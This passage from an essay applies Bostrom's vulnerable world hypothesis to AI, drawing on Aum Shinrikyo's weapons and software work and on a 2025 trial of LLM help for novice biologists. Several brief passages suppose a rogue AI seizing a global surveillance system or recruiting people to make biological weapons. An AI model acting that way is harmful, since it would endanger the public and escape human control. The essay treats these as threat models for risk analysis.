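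Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which holds today, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

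The easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. A rogue superintelligence would be more like the disease, because a single one could be enough to end civilisation.

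On this account, defence fails when an attack takes few resources, protection is slow or impossible, and someone wants to cause destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Suppose one person in 10,000 had the skill and equipment to build a rogue superintelligence, and destructive people were as likely to have them as anyone else. The expected number of capable attackers would then be 0.8, and the chance of at least one would be about 55% (1 − e^(−0.8)). Careless builders who meant no harm would add to the risk.

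Bostrom guesses that persuading half of the destructive people to give up would cut this type of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful the next dangerous technology will be. Suppose the technology could let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of roughly four factors of ten, each equally likely. Half as many attackers would each need twice the destructive power to do the same total damage. A doubling is about 0.3 of a factor of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), so the chance of devastation would fall by 0.3/4, or about 7.5 percentage points.

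Szilard's imaginary bomb differs from AI because a second bomb can't shield a city from the first, while a second AI system may be able to repair software, trace an intruder or design a vaccine. The bomb also leaves no time between its first use and its last, but an AI system that starts on a few chips might need weeks or months to gather the means to do serious harm. The companies' lead protects everyone if stronger systems reliably beat weaker ones. Even a very large lead may not be enough, though, if some form of attack remains far easier than defence at every level of ability.

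### Preventive policing and the danger of tyranny

Bostrom considers several remedies and finds only two that could deal with most black balls. One is much stronger global governance. The other, which matters more for lone actors, is preventive policing so effective that a state can intercept almost anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction.

He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI software would monitor the recordings as they arrive, and an officer would review anything suspicious and could send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

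The system would have to be in place before anyone needed it, because someone might use a dangerous discovery within hours or days of its publication. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would make oppression more likely, because the next government might use those powers. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

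He has two partial answers. Engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could use it, and so that officials saw only the information they needed. A system built carefully in calm times might also be less dangerous than one that a frightened government throws together after a disaster. He doesn't claim that these answers settle the matter, and he acknowledges that his paper gives almost no space to the disadvantages.

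The objection is strong, and for AI there are two more. First, the tags would work well for "easy nukes", because an officer could recognise a battery and two sheets of glass, but much less well for a learning algorithm. The cameras would record every line of the code, but it would look like any other program until it succeeded. Second, the system would be a valuable target for a rogue AI, since whoever took control of it could watch everyone on Earth.

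Bostrom, Narayanan and Kapoor all believe that limiting dangerous abilities to a few actors would take extreme measures once those abilities became cheap to acquire. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a reason not to try, while Bostrom thinks the measures might be justified if the alternative were the end of civilisation. The dispute over chip registers is a milder version of this disagreement.

### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons and its software

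Bostrom names Aum Shinrikyo as a group that sought both nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. The cult is the best available test of what a small, rich and determined group can do. According to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, it ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme of any non-state group. As far as anyone knows, those weapons never killed anybody. The anthrax that members sprayed from a building in Tokyo in 1993 was a strain used to vaccinate animals.

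Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the main study of these efforts, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on insiders' accounts. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that some of those interviewed were on death row. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig attributes the failure to the "hands-on feel" needed to grow bacteria, whereas a trained chemist can make a chemical weapon by following the recipe. The cult did make sarin, the nerve gas in its subway attack, which killed at least 12 people and injured thousands but fell far short of the apocalypse the cult had in mind. It got nowhere near a working nuclear weapon, although *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) describes serious engineering work towards one.

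According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), the subway attack helped convince several senior American politicians and scholars that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. More than 30 years after the attack, no terrorist is known to have killed thousands of people with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This is evidence against alarming predictions, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, who agrees that no black ball has appeared yet. Bleek also found that repeated failure didn't dissuade the cult, so a similar group might still be trying if an easier method became available.

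By Bleek's count, the only other known non-state attempt to make aerosol weapons succeeded. In 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, though some scientists doubt it. If the FBI is right, one man did what a wealthy cult couldn't, because a better-equipped institution had given him the proper training and equipment.

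Aum was much better at software. CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies* reprints a New York Times report that computer companies affiliated with the cult had written programs for at least 10 government agencies and more than 80 large Japanese companies. They did this work in the years before March 2000, while the whole country knew about the subway attack. Computing's *Cult fears stall Japanese roll out* adds that members had worked as subcontractors on a network linking 20 army garrisons.

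The authorities found out almost by accident. The Japan Times' *State agencies did business with Aum company* (2000) reported that police raided the cult's premises because they suspected a member of lying in an apartment rental contract, and then found the Defense Agency among the customers of the cult's software company. The Japan Times' *Agencies examine software supplied by Aum-linked firms* (2000) reported that the army held back a communications system after learning that its firewall had been penetrable during development. None of these reports describes an attack through the software, and the company seems to have been mainly a way to earn money. Ordinary commercial programming is also very different from AI research. Still, the case counts against the idea that better-equipped opponents would notice in time, since this opponent was a national government dealing with the most notorious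 group in the country.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Aum had no AI to advise it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such advice can replace hands-on skill. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

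The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle living cells, while a chatbot mostly describes it.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people completed the central tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group did better at keeping human cells alive, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the others. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about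 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials in secret, which made the work easier than a real attempt, but other conditions, such as the eight-week limit, made it harder. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. The results apply more to beginners than to people like Aum's chemists, who might benefit more from the same advice because they can tell when it is wrong.

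### What changes when the weapon is software

Aum and the novices had instructions but couldn't carry them out. Someone who downloads an AI model receives the finished product, which works as well for a beginner as for its makers. The equivalent in biology would be receiving a live virus in the post. If one person in 10,000 can do a difficult piece of AI research and puts the result online, the other 9,999 can use it without having that skill.

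Programmers also get faster feedback. Many programming mistakes produce an error message within seconds, and the programmer can try again for free, while a failed cell culture may waste days. So the two cases are poor evidence that a modifier would fail. They are better evidence about someone trying to discover a new method alone, because that kind of research depends on judgment that people learn slowly and find hard to write down. Unlike Aum's chemists, who had a recipe for sarin, someone trying to build superintelligence would have no recipe to follow.

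Defenders can copy software too. A company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to every customer within hours, whereas a vaccine has to be made in factories and given in clinics. But attackers can target machines whose owners haven't installed the fix.

The laboratory evidence becomes relevant again if a rogue system has to act in the physical world. A system trying to make a biological weapon would need people to do the laboratory work, and most people it could recruit would be as unskilled as the participants in the trial. It might teach them far better than the models of 2025 did, or hire professionals who didn't know what they were making. Companies that sell DNA and laboratory equipment could help stop it by refusing suspicious orders, even if they didn't know an AI had placed them.
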